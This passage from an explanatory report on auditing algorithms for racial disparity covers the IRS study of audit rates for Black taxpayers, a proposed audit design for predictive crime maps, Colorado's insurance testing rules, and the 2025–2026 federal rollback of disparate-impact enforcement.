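- **Probabilistic estimate:** a taxpayer with a 70% probability of being Black counts as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black taxpayer.
- **Linear estimate:** the researchers plot audits against the probability of being Black and fit a straight line. The gap is the difference between the line's values at 100% and at 0%.

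These two estimates resemble the neighbourhood model and Goodman's regression, but they use each taxpayer's estimated probability of being Black instead of a group's share of a place's population. As in monotone ecological inference, the true gap in audit rates lies between the two estimates if Black taxpayers face more audits than non-Black taxpayers with the same estimated probability, and if, among taxpayers of the same race, those with a higher estimated probability face more audits.

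To check both conditions, the researchers matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina's voter records, which include race. Both associations were positive, and less complete data from six other states gave similar results. North Carolina may still differ from the rest of the country, though both associations stayed positive when the researchers reweighted the sample to resemble the national population.

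The probabilistic method put the audit rate at 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for everyone else, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The linear method put the gap at 1.34 points. By these estimates, Black taxpayers were 2.9 to 4.7 times as likely to be audited. This range is narrower than the one for Covid vaccination because names and small neighbourhoods predict race far better than a county's vote predicts one resident's party. Kallus and colleagues' assumption-free bounds were too wide to show which group the IRS audited more.

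### Why the tax gap arose

In the main breakdown, most of the gap came from differences among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to workers on low and middle incomes that is larger for those with children. Black claimants were 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to be audited as other claimants. About a fifth of the gap arose because Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit and the IRS audits claimants more than other taxpayers. Other reasonable breakdowns attribute between 32% and 83% of the gap to the differences among claimants.

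Elzayn and colleagues found that Black claimants had higher audit rates even among people who had underpaid by similar amounts. To make this comparison, they needed about 72,000 IRS audits of randomly chosen taxpayers, since ordinary audits provide no information about people the agency didn't select.

They then used the random audits to simulate different selection rules. An algorithm designed to find wrongly claimed credits selected Black claimants more often than others, while one designed to find the largest total underpayment selected them less often. The IRS has said publicly that its main program for these audits targets wrongly claimed credits.

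The two goals select different claimants. Those who underpay by the largest amounts often have undeclared business income and are disproportionately non-Black. Black claimants more often appear to break the rules on which children they can claim, and those errors show up mainly as excess credits. A race-blind policy decision about which kind of error to pursue therefore produced much of the disparity. There is also weaker evidence that the prediction model made the disparity worse, perhaps because its information on child custody and parenthood predicted errors less well for one group than for another.

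Here too, the result depends on what the auditor counts as legitimate risk. Adjusting for wrongly claimed credits would have explained away a good part of the gap, but adjusting for all unpaid tax would not. Pursuing total underpayment would recover more money, but each tax audit would cost more, because checking a business's income takes more work than sending a letter asking for proof that a child lives at home.

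The first version of the study appeared in January 2023. That May, IRS commissioner Danny Werfel told the chair of the Senate Finance Committee that the agency's own initial findings supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers might be audited at a higher rate than their share of the population would suggest. In September, Werfel announced that the IRS would substantially reduce its audits by mail of this credit and several others. Fewer audits reduce the burden on Black claimants, but they don't change the ratio between the audit rates of Black and other claimants unless the selection rule changes too.

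### An audit for a crime map

A place-based system can discriminate through where it sends officers, what they do there, or later decisions about residents. No single test would cover all three, so a workable audit would combine five parts.

| Part of the audit | Failure it can detect | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure by group | Police patrol one group's streets more | Scores, patrol locations and census data for areas at least as small as the map's |
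| Several sets of boundaries | A gap that one choice of areas hides | The same data by block, with boundaries that the police didn't choose |
| Stops and their results inside each place | Officers treat neighbours differently | The time, place, reason and result of each stop, and the person's ethnicity |
| Reported crime kept apart from discovered crime | Patrols create the records that justify them | A label on each record showing who reported it, and a survey of victims |
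| A log of decisions about persons | A street's score becomes a judgment of someone who lives there | A record of each time an officer or program uses a score in a decision about someone |

The auditor should measure exposure to patrols as well as scores, since officers in some cities ignored most of the boxes PredPol flagged. This requires location data from patrol cars, which many forces already collect.

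Records of whom officers stopped can separate the three patterns in the earlier table, and search results can provide further evidence of discrimination. If officers find weapons or drugs on 10% of the people they search from group 1 and 20% from group 0, they may be searching group 1 on weaker suspicion. This isn't conclusive, because the same gap could appear if officers required the same minimum suspicion of everyone but group 0 included more people who were obviously carrying weapons or drugs.

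**Reported crime.** The auditor can rerun the map using only crimes that residents reported. If Riverside's score then falls from five times Hillside's to twice Hillside's, crimes that police discovered themselves account for the drop. The auditor can use a survey of victims to check whether residents of the two districts are equally likely to report crimes. Such a survey is probably the closest a police force could get to the random audits the IRS uses for this purpose.

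**Decisions about persons.** A log will miss whatever officers fail to record, so the auditor needs an independent check, such as examining stops made away from drivers' homes. If drivers from high-scoring streets are stopped more often than other drivers on the same road across town, officers may be stopping them because of their home street's score or reputation. Differences in age or driving could also explain the gap, so it would justify further investigation but wouldn't be proof.

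For a before-and-after test of a ban on personal scores, the audit has to begin before the ban and follow the people on the old list. This creates a conflict, because someone must keep the list to show that the police have stopped using it. An independent auditor could hold the list in coded form, with no police access, and delete it after a fixed period.

Much the same design works for a group-level model, such as one that gives every pupil their school's score. Enrolment records replace the census, and the auditor compares how teachers or police treat pupils within each school. The predictability and proxy-use tests are still useful before anyone buys such a system, when it has no results to examine.

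### Colorado regulates the result

Few organisations will run an audit like this unless a law gives them a reason to. Colorado's insurance law, passed in 2021, applies regardless of the unit of analysis, so an insurer can't escape it by scoring postcodes instead of people. The law covers outside data about consumers, including their location, and algorithms that use such data. An insurer discriminates unfairly if its use of the data has a disproportionately negative outcome for a protected group that goes beyond a reasonable correlation with the underlying insurance practice, such as the cost of claims.

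The state's Division of Insurance began with rules on governance, which require insurers to document and oversee their models. These took effect for life insurers in 2023, and the Division extended them to car and health insurers in 2025. In September 2023 it also published a draft rule on statistical testing for life insurance. Under the draft, an insurer would:

1. Estimate applicants' race from first names, surnames and addresses.
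2. Compare approval rates and prices between white applicants and Black, Hispanic and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants, after adjusting for factors such as age and tobacco use.
3. Investigate which outside data are responsible if a difference is statistically significant and reaches 5 percentage points for approvals or 5% for prices.

Under the draft, the regulator decides what is legitimate by naming the factors for which an insurer may adjust. The draft's weak point is the estimate of race. If an insurer used location to set prices, the errors in estimated race would be related to the prices, and a real difference of 6% could appear as 4% and not trigger further testing. Reporting a range, as the tax study did, would reduce that risk. The estimate also can't be used to test for discrimination by religion, disability or sexual orientation, all of which the law covers.

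### The federal retreat from disparate impact

These audits mostly detect disparate impact, since they measure unequal results and rarely reveal intent. The US federal government has been abandoning the disparate-impact standard since April 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to give its enforcement low priority. His executive order also revoked presidential approval of some of the Justice Department's disparate-impact rules under Title VI, according to Holland & Knight's *Executive Order* (2025). In December 2025 the department removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations, which apply to the police forces it funds.

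The most detailed change is in credit. Since 1977, the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act had included an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removes it. The CFPB argues that the Act lacks the language about effects found in other civil-rights laws, and that the original regulators relied only on congressional reports. The CFPB acknowledges that those reports support an effects test, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on the question.

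The new rule took effect on 21 July 2026, but the CFPB had already changed how it supervised lenders. *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (Venable, 2026) reports that the bureau told Congress that spring it no longer used disparate impact in supervision and was instead looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. A lender that prices loans by postcode is unlikely to leave such evidence. Brad Lipton, a former senior CFPB official, told Bloomberg Government that the rule invited large companies to discriminate by race (*US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule*).

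Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued in Washington, D.C., in May 2026. The plaintiffs include BLDS and SolasAI, companies that test lending models for disparities and could lose business if lenders no longer need such tests. The plaintiffs didn't ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and both sides will file arguments until 12 January 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), which expects the dispute to reach the Supreme Court. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the other lawsuit on 29 October, according to a press release from the plaintiffs' lawyers, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

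Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) points out that disparate-impact claims remain possible for home loans under the Fair Housing Act and for other credit under some state laws. Employees can still bring them under Title VII. But the 2025 order also told the attorney general to examine whether federal law overrides state disparate-impact rules, according to the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*. If the federal government made that argument and won, the ruling could threaten laws like Colorado's, which require companies to look for unintended disparities.
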